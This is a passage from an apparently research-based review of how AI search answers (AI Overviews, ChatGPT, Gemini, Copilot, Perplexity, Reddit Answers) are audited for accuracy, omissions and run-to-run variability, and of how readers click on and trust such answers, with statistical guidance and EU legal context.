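unevenness = (|p₁ − m| + |p₂ − m| + … + |p_K − m|) ÷ K

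If three pages have coverages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the unevenness is 0.2. The systems' average unevenness ranged from 0.164 to 0.178. AI Overviews scored slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini, but the difference was no longer significant on the 338 queries for which both had usable scores.

AI Overviews reflected some kinds of cited pages much less than others. Coverage of forum and social media pages was 22.1 percentage points below that of the average page cited beside them, and coverage of pages with a negative tone was 13.8 points below. Wikipedia was 5.4 points above. A Reddit link may therefore suggest that an overview reflects people's experiences when little of the overview's text matches the thread. That could be a sensible way to treat Reddit, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that every source deserves equal weight. The scoring method may also explain part of the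 gap. Short pages seemed badly neglected too when the researchers scored each page by its best passage, but most of that effect disappeared when they used its average passage.

Checking whether each claim is supported can't detect omissions, because it examines only the statements in the answer. If all the cited pages carried the same warning and the answer left it out, the omission wouldn't change any score. To notice it, someone has to know that the warning belongs in the answer.

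### What journalists found in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest reviews by people with that kind of knowledge. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions were based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The reviewers, 271 journalists who did not know which assistant had written each answer, judged 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 to questions of local interest.

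Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers to the shared questions, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Some of the criteria require a reviewer to know more than others do.

| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: the sources given support the claims | 31% | Mostly the answer and its sources |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | The facts as they stood that day |
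| Accuracy of quotations alone | 12% of answers with quotations | The answer and its sources |
| Context: enough facts and viewpoints for a non-expert to understand | 14% | Knowledge of what is missing |
| Opinion kept apart from fact | 6% | Knowledge of whose view it is and who disputes it |
| No opinion added to the broadcaster's own reporting | 6% of answers that used it | The source, and an ear for loaded words |

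Including Gemini raises the overall share of answers with a significant issue from about 34% to 45%. Gemini had such an issue in 76% of its answers, mainly because 42% of them had no link to a specific page. Answers without such links are hard to check, but their text may still be sound.

The figures for context and opinion are more useful for judging answers that would pass a claim-by-claim check. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with 10% to 13% for the other assistants. Sweden's SVT suggested that Copilot's answers were too short to explain complicated subjects. About 45% of all the answers lacked some context if minor issues are included.

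When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but the scientists had recorded 219 disasters and had enough information to study only 29 of them. Climate change had made 25 of those 29 worse, or 86%, while the answer made the share look like 11%. A careful checker might object to the word "analysed", but someone who only looked for the numbers in the source would miss the error.

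Other answers have the same faults as the Verdalin example. Copilot told Czech Radio, as a fact, that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra gave that as his opinion. Asked about Chinese exports, Copilot used an article about a radio debate and reported only one of the two sides. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the US Geological Survey had initially estimated that the Myanmar earthquake could have killed more than 10,000 people. RTVE's reviewer noted that the Survey's model had given a 35% chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, a probability that "could" doesn't convey.

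Answers had the most problems when the question required interpretation or the facts were changing quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers that BBC journalists judged to have a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. This happened even though the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first test and free versions in the second. However, the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which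 would have made the test easier.

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the October 2025 figures. All four assistants have changed since then, so 45% may not be their current error rate.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer review, found a milder version of the same problems. Staff at the British fact-checking charity judged leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But several models gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These answers again left out a necessary condition, which could lead someone to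 miss out on a benefit or a vote.

### A comparison with medical librarians

Neither review shows whether a human writer would have left out less. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*. Information scientists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, all trained as medical librarians, searched the literature on 45 clinical questions and summarized the evidence on each. In early 2025 a colleague put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok 3. Pairs of information scientists then compared the main points of the 225 chatbot answers with those of the human summaries.

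They judged 47 of the 225 answers (20.9%) to be in total alignment with the human summary, 177 (78.7%) in partial alignment and one in none. In 151 of the 177 partial cases, the two texts did not conflict, but one or both included points that the other lacked. Only 27 answers (12%) disagreed with the summary on anything.

Most of the differences were therefore omissions. The human summary included points the chatbot left out in 132 comparisons, and the chatbot included points the human left out in 70. The human summaries were also much longer, averaging 1,668 words compared with 286 to 497 for the chatbots, so it is more surprising that the chatbots so often included something the librarian had left out.

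The study did not establish which omissions mattered. A point that appeared in only one answer might have been an essential warning, a minor detail or, if it came from a chatbot, an invention. Even the one complete mismatch may not have been an error, because ChatGPT and the librarian may have given different sides of a real dispute. ChatGPT had cited research for a conclusion about stroke patients that was the opposite of the librarian's, and other chatbots presented ChatGPT's conclusion as one of several in the literature.

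### The limits of expert review

Expert review is slow. The Vanderbilt team spends about eight hours on a typical summary, so 45 summaries take about 360 hours before any comparison begins. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The products also change faster than people can review them. The EBU collected its answers in June 2025 and published its study in October, and in between OpenAI replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

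Reviewers may also apply different standards. For the same 30 questions, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the share with a significant context issue ranged from 4% to 24%. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. To separate these explanations, several newsrooms would have to rate the same answers. The broadcasters did recheck every significant issue their journalists had reported, which would have removed false alarms but done less to find faults the journalists had missed.

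The reviewers also had a stake in the outcome. The EBU uses the results to argue that publishers need more control over their content and that regulators should act. CBC/Radio-Canada took part and is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. The criterion about added opinion protects a broadcaster's reputation for impartiality more directly than it protects the reader. For example, Germany's ARD objected when Gemini attributed to its news service the view that limiting global warming is crucial.

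The wording of the prompts may have caused some of the faults. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC, and the EBU suspects that the request was the reason. At Vanderbilt, one member of each pair had written the summary under comparison, and both knew which text was the chatbot's. These problems are a reason for caution about the totals, which depend on where reviewers draw the line between a minor issue and a significant one. They don't make the individual examples wrong, and anyone can check the 25 and the 29 in the weather case.

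The EBU study also applied its criteria only to AI answers. Ordinary news articles leave out context too, and a page of ranked results on the Myanmar earthquake might list several death tolls from different days. Because the study scored neither, the 45% can't show whether a reader would have done better with a search engine.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, which had taken part in the EBU study, did make such a comparison in 2026. It worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions that assumed a false story from China, Iran or Russia was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda and spread it less often than search engines did. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel,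 2026), six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while four search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%).

The search engines did worse even though their test was arguably easier. NPR failed a page only if all the relevant links gave false information, so one good link was enough to pass. AI summaries on the results pages failed more often than the links did, although Google's, which appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers NPR had failed still gave useful context. The first objection is fair, because someone who asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery has already accepted the false story, and most searches don't start from propaganda.

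## How can outsiders audit answers that change from run to run?

NPR's reporters put 30 questions to six chatbots once each, which produced 180 answers. If they had asked again an hour later, some answers would probably have been different, and the count of 12 failures might have been 9 or 15. Ranked results change too, but less. An auditor therefore needs to know how much answers vary, and why, before drawing conclusions from a single round of tests.

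### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Most products choose partly at random, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, although tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice when two words are almost equally probable.

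Retrieval varies as well. A system that writes its own searches may word them differently on each run, the index gains and loses pages every day, and companies replace their models. Results can also depend on who is asking. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* tested some of these effects by running 100 queries twice at the same moment, from two American cities and on two kinds of device. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the two source lists, where 1 means the lists were identical.

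| Difference between the two runs | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| City | 0.64 | – | 0.76 |
| Device | 0.55 | – | 0.69 |
| City and device | 0.55 | – | 0.67 |

No system returned the same sources twice, even when the search was identical. Changing the location from Newark, New Jersey, to Austin, Texas, made almost no further difference, though this may not apply to searches from other countries. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer mattered more, partly because AI Overviews cited more pages on phones.

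Small changes in wording also mattered. The researchers edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by shortening "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list, fell from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ranked results. Gemini's overlap barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.50, but its sources were already unstable. Answers whose sources changed more also changed more in their text.

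Much less is known about how a user's personal history affects the answers. When one of the researchers searched by hand from a signed-in browser, repeated searches agreed slightly better than the automated ones had. This doesn't show how much answers would differ between two people with different histories. Xu and colleagues used a new browser with no history for every query, and they list the effect of user profiles among the questions they could not answer.

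### Changes over minutes and months

Kirsten and colleagues repeated their comparison after about two months, in September 2025. The pages behind AI Overviews had a Jaccard similarity of 18% with those from the first round, compared with 45% for ranked results. It is easy to misread these figures as the share of each list that came back. For two lists of equal length with similarity J,

share of each list that recurs = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

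so about three in ten of an overview's pages recurred, and about six in ten ranked results.

The web and the systems can both change in two months. In the simultaneous runs above, the similarity was 66% for AI Overviews and 78% for ranked results. The queries were different, so the comparison is rough, but randomness seems to explain less than half of the change in the overviews' sources. The rest is probably drift, such as new pages or a revised model. The content drifted less than the sources, since each system still covered about the same share of the distinct points on a topic.

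Kirsten and colleagues also asked each generative system their yes-or-no questions at the start, five minutes later and a day later. Another language model labelled every reply as yes, no or mixed. The table shows how often the label changed from the first reply.

| System | 5 minutes, temperature 0 | 1 day, temperature 0 | 5 minutes, default | 1 day, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, optional search | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
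| GPT-4o, always searches | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

Answers changed only slightly more often after a day than after five minutes, so most of these changes must come from the systems rather than from news or new pages. Setting the temperature to zero halved the rate of change for the version of GPT-4o that seldom searches, but it made no difference to Perplexity's rate over five minutes.

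Outsiders cannot set the temperature of AI Overviews, so its row contains two repeats of the same test. One gave 17% after five minutes and the other 11%. With about 200 questions, each percentage has a standard error of two or three points, and many of the differences between systems are too small to interpret.

These rates would probably be lower for everyday questions, which are easier to judge. The labelling model may also have labelled similar replies differently, especially near the line between "yes" and "mixed". The study gives no comparable rate for ranked results.

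Some of the changes were contradictions. One AI Overview answered no when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, and another answered yes five minutes later. At least one was wrong, so repeating a question can expose an error even when the auditor doesn't know the right answer. Agreement between runs proves much less, because a system can make the same mistake every time.

### Does the search or the writing change?

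An answer may change because the system found different pages or because the model wrote about the same pages differently. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, separated these causes in Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's forums and combines posts and comments into an answer.

They took posts from 20 forums where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health and law, and had a language model condense each post into a short query. They then sent all 10,000 queries to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. Half of the queries came from large forums, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and half from smaller ones, with a median of 210,000.

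| Result | Large forums | Small forums |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Queries with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median similarity of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Near-identical text when the sources were identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Near-identical text when the sources differed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Reddit Answers nearly always produced the same text when it found the same posts, and almost never did when it found different ones. Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all the variation begins with retrieval. However, the same pattern would appear if Reddit sometimes returned a stored answer along with its old sources. The researchers state that the system generates a new answer to each query, but they could not inspect its internals. Repeated answers usually stayed close in meaning even when the text changed, with an average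 similarity of 0.91 for large forums, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same forum.

Because of the difference between large and small forums, an audit that tested only popular subjects would make the system look more stable than it is for people with unusual questions.

Refusals hardly varied. Reddit Answers refused about 1% of queries, and for 99.5% of queries it either refused in all three runs or answered in all three. One run would therefore be enough to study refusals, but not sources.

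By repeating queries, the researchers also showed that some biases persisted across runs. Every query came from a real post, so they knew at least one page that was relevant to it. The system listed that post for 35.7% of the queries from large forums and 42.6% of those from small ones. It found the post for mostly the same queries each time, and was more likely to find posts with more votes. Within a discussion, it favoured comments that were already prominent. It also removed most signs that a person was describing their own experience, so a reader could easily mistake that experience for general advice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of the words in the answers.

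Reddit Answers searches a single website, so retrieval may play a larger or smaller part in systems that search the whole web.

### How many questions, and how many repeats?

An auditor who can score only 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times each. Suppose a system always answers four-fifths of questions correctly and gets each of the others wrong on half of all runs, so that 10% of its answers are wrong overall.

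The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In this example, 0.04 of that is variance between queries, because some questions are harder than others. The other 0.05 is variance within queries, because the answer to the same question changes. If an auditor asks n questions m times each, the standard error (roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

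standard error = √(0.04 ÷ n + 0.05 ÷ (n × m))

| Design | Answers to score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 questions, five times | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 questions, once | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

For measuring the average, new questions are a much better use of the budget than repeats. With 200 questions, no number of repeats could bring the standard error below 1.4 points, because the result would still depend on which questions were chosen. An auditor who treated the 1,000 answers to 200 questions as independent would report a standard error of 0.95 points instead of the correct 1.6.

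If a system gets 40 of 200 questions wrong about half the time and answers the rest correctly, one run would show errors on about 20 of the 40, and the other 20 would look fine. An auditor couldn't tell from that run alone whether the system always gets the same tenth of questions wrong. After five runs, only about one of the 40 would have shown no errors.

Two runs of each question are enough to estimate how unstable the system is, because the variance within queries is half the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. Here they would disagree on 10% of the questions, so the variance would be 0.05. A sensible compromise is to ask many questions once and repeat a random sample of them.

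Repeated runs are more useful when the auditor wants to detect a change, such as the effect of a new model. If the auditor asks the same 200 questions before and after, differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. Assuming the true error rates haven't changed, the standard error of the measured difference is then about 2.2 percentage points with one run per question in each round, and 1.0 with five. With 200 new questions in the second round and one run per question in each round, it would be 3.0.

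### Why one day's sample can mislead

Companies that want AI systems to cite their websites face the same statistical problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), by Sielinski of the company IQRush, proposes a way to measure how often a system cites each site. The method doesn't measure accuracy, but it applies to any audit that counts sources.

He sent 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Perplexity, ChatGPT's search and Gemini once a day for nine days in February 2026. For each site he calculated

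citation share = citations of the site ÷ citations of all sites

He estimated the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 200 answers at random from the 200 collected, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

In one sample about running gear, ChatGPT's search gave Tom's Guide a citation share of about 9.5% (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The gap of 3.5 points could be due to chance, because the widths of the intervals imply that it has a standard error of about two points. Overlapping intervals alone don't always mean that a difference is due to chance.

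A bootstrap interval from a single day can be narrow and still miss the longer-term figure, because resampling one day's answers can't show how the next day's will differ. In Sielinski's results, *National Geographic*'s website had 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over the nine days was 0.5%.

Sielinski estimates that an audit needs about 40 to 50 queries for Gemini, 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for ChatGPT's search to keep the interval within five percentage points wide. These numbers come from three shopping topics and may not suit others. He also advises choosing the number of queries in advance. For ChatGPT's search, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as he added queries, so an auditor who stopped when it was narrow would report too much certainty.

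### Collecting the evidence

Large audits need software to submit the queries, and search companies try to block it. Xu and colleagues removed the marker that identifies an automated browser and typed each query one character at a time with random pauses. When Google showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, they did not try to get past it but retried later with a fresh browser, up to 20 times. All their queries came from Northern Virginia, so their results describe what Google shows in the United States.

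Audits can also record wrong data because Google regularly changes the code of its results page. A program that found the AI Overview yesterday may miss it today and record that there was none. Xu and colleagues searched for the small icon beside the words "AI Overview" and then clicked "Show more" to get the full text. For seven queries, the code contained a hidden message that no overview was available, and a simpler program could have counted that message as an overview.

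Some researchers avoid these problems by using a developer interface, which lets one program send queries directly to another, but it may not behave like the product that the public uses. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* checked this for SerpApi, which supplied its Google results. The sources of AI Overviews collected by hand matched SerpApi's as closely as two SerpApi runs matched each other, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.67 in both cases. This supports using SerpApi to study which pages Google cites, but it doesn't show that the developer version of Gemini behaves like the Gemini app. Google's developer interface gives auditors more information, because it returns a record of the searches that Gemini ran, but its answers may be less representative of what the public sees.

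Cited pages can change before anyone checks them, as the weather forecasts in Xu's study did. An auditor can save a copy of each page immediately, or compute a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the text does. Sielinski used checksums and found that most of the leading cited pages stayed the same from day to day while their citation shares changed. A changed checksum is harder to interpret, because the change to the page may be trivial. Pages from Runner's World appeared to change every day, possibly because of a timestamp or an advertisement.

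Outsiders rarely see what the model received, and this is the largest gap in their audits. If an overview gives the wrong date, the retrieved passage may have had the wrong date or no date, or the model may have misread it. Goyal and colleagues could examine the search separately from the writing because Reddit Answers sends the browser a list of the posts behind each answer. With most systems, an auditor sees only the citations.

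### What an audit should publish

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audits repeat their queries, report how much the sources overlap and include this variation in the margin of error. The obstacles above suggest a longer list:

- The exact queries and how the researchers chose them
- The product, interface, model version if known, account status, device, location and time of each run
- The number of runs, including those that met a CAPTCHA, a refusal or a page with no AI answer
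- The full text of every answer, with saved copies or checksums of the cited pages
- The scoring instructions and the results of any human checks
- The error rate, with a margin of error that allows for repeated queries
- The share of queries on which repeated runs disagreed

The code and data that Xu and colleagues released cover much of this list. But their figure of 11.0% for unsupported claims doesn't show whether the same overviews would fail again. Some queries came up more than once because they trended for several days, but they did not design the study to measure how the answers varied.

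### What access does the law give?

Researchers could avoid some of these obstacles if companies gave them data directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires this in some cases. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A national regulator must approve them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Article 40(12) covers data already public on a service's interface, which researchers, including those at non-profits, can use without vetting.

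On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

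The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but less clearly covers answers the chatbot gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't seem to separate the two functions. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. An auditor might therefore have a stronger claim to data about answers with web sources than about answers from internal knowledge, which are harder to check.

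AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated under the DSA in 2023. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that the DSA could apply to a large AI model built into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. AI Overviews fit that description, and researchers already treat them as covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using its vetted-researcher access to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites.

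Requests for this access must concern a systemic risk, such as harm to elections, public health or children. Wrong medical answers would probably qualify, but wrong answers about lawn weeds might not. Designated companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their legal duties, but the audit need not measure how often their answers are wrong.

The DSA also allows companies to ask for changes to a request if they don't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken the security of their service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified, because search logs contain people's private questions and a full account of how a system chooses its sources would help anyone trying to manipulate it. But these reasons are weaker when an auditor asks only for the passages the model received in response to the auditor's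 own test queries, since those passages contain no other user's questions.

European competition law also gives access to some of Google's data, but to rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a July 2026 decision based on the Digital Markets Act, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has also examined AI Overviews, according to Xu and colleagues, but its concerns are competition and consumer protection, not data for researchers.

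Xu and colleagues want companies to offer auditing interfaces or sign data-sharing agreements with independent researchers. Reddit has no research interface for its AI answers, so Goyal and colleagues had to collect them through the public website. The Commission designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT, so from January vetted researchers studying risks in the EU will be able to ask Reddit for data on how it selects the posts it uses in its answers.

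## Do readers open the sources, and what makes them trust an answer?

Many of the faults described so far are visible only when someone opens a cited page. Auditors do this for thousands of claims at a time, but an ordinary reader has a few seconds to decide whether one answer is worth checking. Some researchers have recorded what people click on during their everyday searches, and others have shown people answers and asked how much they trust them.

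### Searching with AI Overviews hidden

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment reported in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They paid 1,065 people in the United States to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed every AI Overview and moved the rest of the page up for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

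Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. The table gives the April 2026 draft's figures on organic clicks for the first two groups. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites.

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With an overview | Searches without an organic click | 72% | 54% |
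| Overview at the top of the page | Organic clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | Organic clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Without an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Without an overview | Searches without an organic click | 50% | 47% |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, and the two groups clicked about equally often. More than 95% of participants in these groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so few can have guessed what the experiment was about.

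In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger effects. Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% (38% in the draft) and increased searches without a click by 34.5% (33% in the draft).

Overviews mainly affected whether people opened anything. In searches where people clicked at least once, the draft's figures imply an average of 1.3 clicks with overviews hidden and 1.4 with them shown. So even when people saw only ranked results, they opened no pages in about half of searches and rarely opened several to compare them.

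The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, which was more than 80% of the time. In those cases, clicks on the first ranked result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Position may not be the only reason, because Google decides where to put each overview and may place it lower when people are looking for a particular website.

People who saw overviews were no more satisfied than people who didn't. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, and they searched about equally often. In the AI Mode group, the ratings were around 3 and clicks were rarer still. But many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed are not a fair sample. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones.

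### Pew's browsing data

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an observational study from a year earlier, found a gap of similar size. It followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. People clicked on a ranked result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

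Pew did not control who saw an overview, so the gap could reflect the kinds of questions that trigger one. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and an overview was still associated with roughly half the odds of a click. They make no causal claim, but the field experiment gives good reason to think that overviews caused much of the difference.

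The click rates themselves are harder to reconcile. Without an overview, people clicked after about half of searches in the experiment but after 15% of page visits in Pew's data. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded clicks directly. Pew Research Center had only the addresses people visited, so it repeated their searches in April and counted a click if the next address matched a link on the new results page. If a link had disappeared by then, Pew would have counted a click on it as someone leaving Google for an unrelated site. Pew's data are therefore better for comparing pages with and without overviews than for estimating how often people click.

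The 1% figure is probably also too low, because Pew checked only the first three links in each overview. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that is 8% of all organic clicks on pages with an overview, people opened about three cited links for every 100 overviews they saw.

### Less checking, or less need to click?

Most of the clicks that disappeared were probably made to find information rather than to check an answer, since people whose overviews were hidden had no AI-written answer to check. Overviews made many of those visits unnecessary, which fits the unchanged satisfaction. But satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who never learns that an answer was wrong may be content with it. Testing whether readers end up with correct beliefs requires a different kind of experiment.

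Click data also miss some checking, because a reader can compare an overview with the snippets below it without opening anything. When someone does click a result below an overview, the data don't show whether they doubted the overview, wanted more detail or never read it.

Whatever the motive, fewer clicks still leave readers with fewer chances to notice who published a page, when, and what the surrounding paragraphs say.

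Agarwal and Sen found no effect of overviews on how long people stayed on the sites they opened or on how many left at once. The lost visits therefore don't seem to have been only quick look-ups, since losing those should have made the remaining visits longer on average. The finding also doesn't support Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors.

There is some evidence that the effect of overviews on clicks depends on people's attitudes to AI. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. When overviews were shown, those who answered 4 or 5 made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the rest. When overviews were hidden, the gap was only 0.02. This would be expected if trust in the overview replaced some clicks, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The result for comfort with AI tools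 was clearer. Overviews reduced clicks per search by 0.28 among people who were comfortable with such tools and by 0.15 among the others. The reduction was also larger for people over 37.

### Identical text with different labels

To isolate what makes people trust an answer, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the content fixed and changed what surrounded it. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from the experimental version of AI Overviews. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

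One group saw the text without links and learned that AI had written it. The other groups saw the same text with one change.

| What changed | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Label: ordinary search, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking confidence | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A rating of helpfulness from other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
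| An explanation of how the system works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small on a seven-point scale, and the label may not have affected trust at all. Each participant rated nine answers, and one person's ratings tend to be similar, so the 44,343 ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. Li and Aral therefore ran a stricter test. They shuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the one they had found. For the label's effect on trust, this happened 27% of the time. The label's effect on sharing passed the test, as did the effects of the links and colours. Participants were more reluctant to share text labelled as AI, but the evidence that they trusted it less is weak.

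The "ordinary search" version showed the AI-written text formatted as a featured snippet instead of showing a ranked list. The experiment therefore compares two labels for a finished answer, and doesn't show whether people trust such an answer more or less than a page of links.

Links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were all valid. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Ratings of the two versions differed by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. This mostly shows that few readers found the bad link, since a broken link looks normal until someone clicks on it and the other links still worked. Participants given links made about one extra click for every three answers. People clicked most on their first answer, but even those whose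 first answer had a bad link did not trust that answer measurably less.

The two remaining questions had no valid version of the answer, because Google's original answers were already faulty. The answer on how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as tax cuts, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in the answers on inflation too, although readers could have noticed the problem from the article's title alone.

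The helpfulness rating had a larger effect than the links, even though it was a random percentage. Answers with a low rating scored 0.21 points below answers with a high one, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the table's average.

In Li and Aral's experiment, green marked statements for which a search had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points below those with both. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only answers would account for nearly all of the average fall in trust of 0.16. That would weaken Li and Aral's conclusion that showing a system's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Orange marked claims that were in fact disputed, so at least part of the lost trust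 was deserved.

### Valid and random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a website ten questions of their choice in March 2024. The website passed the questions to GPT-4 and returned answers of up to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and the web address appeared when the reader moved the mouse over one.

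GPT-4 wrote its answers without using any of the cited pages. The website then searched Google for each finished answer and cited the top results, so even the "valid" citations were unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense. For some participants, the website replaced these citations with random ones from other people's questions.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with valid ones, but trust was still slightly higher than with no citations.

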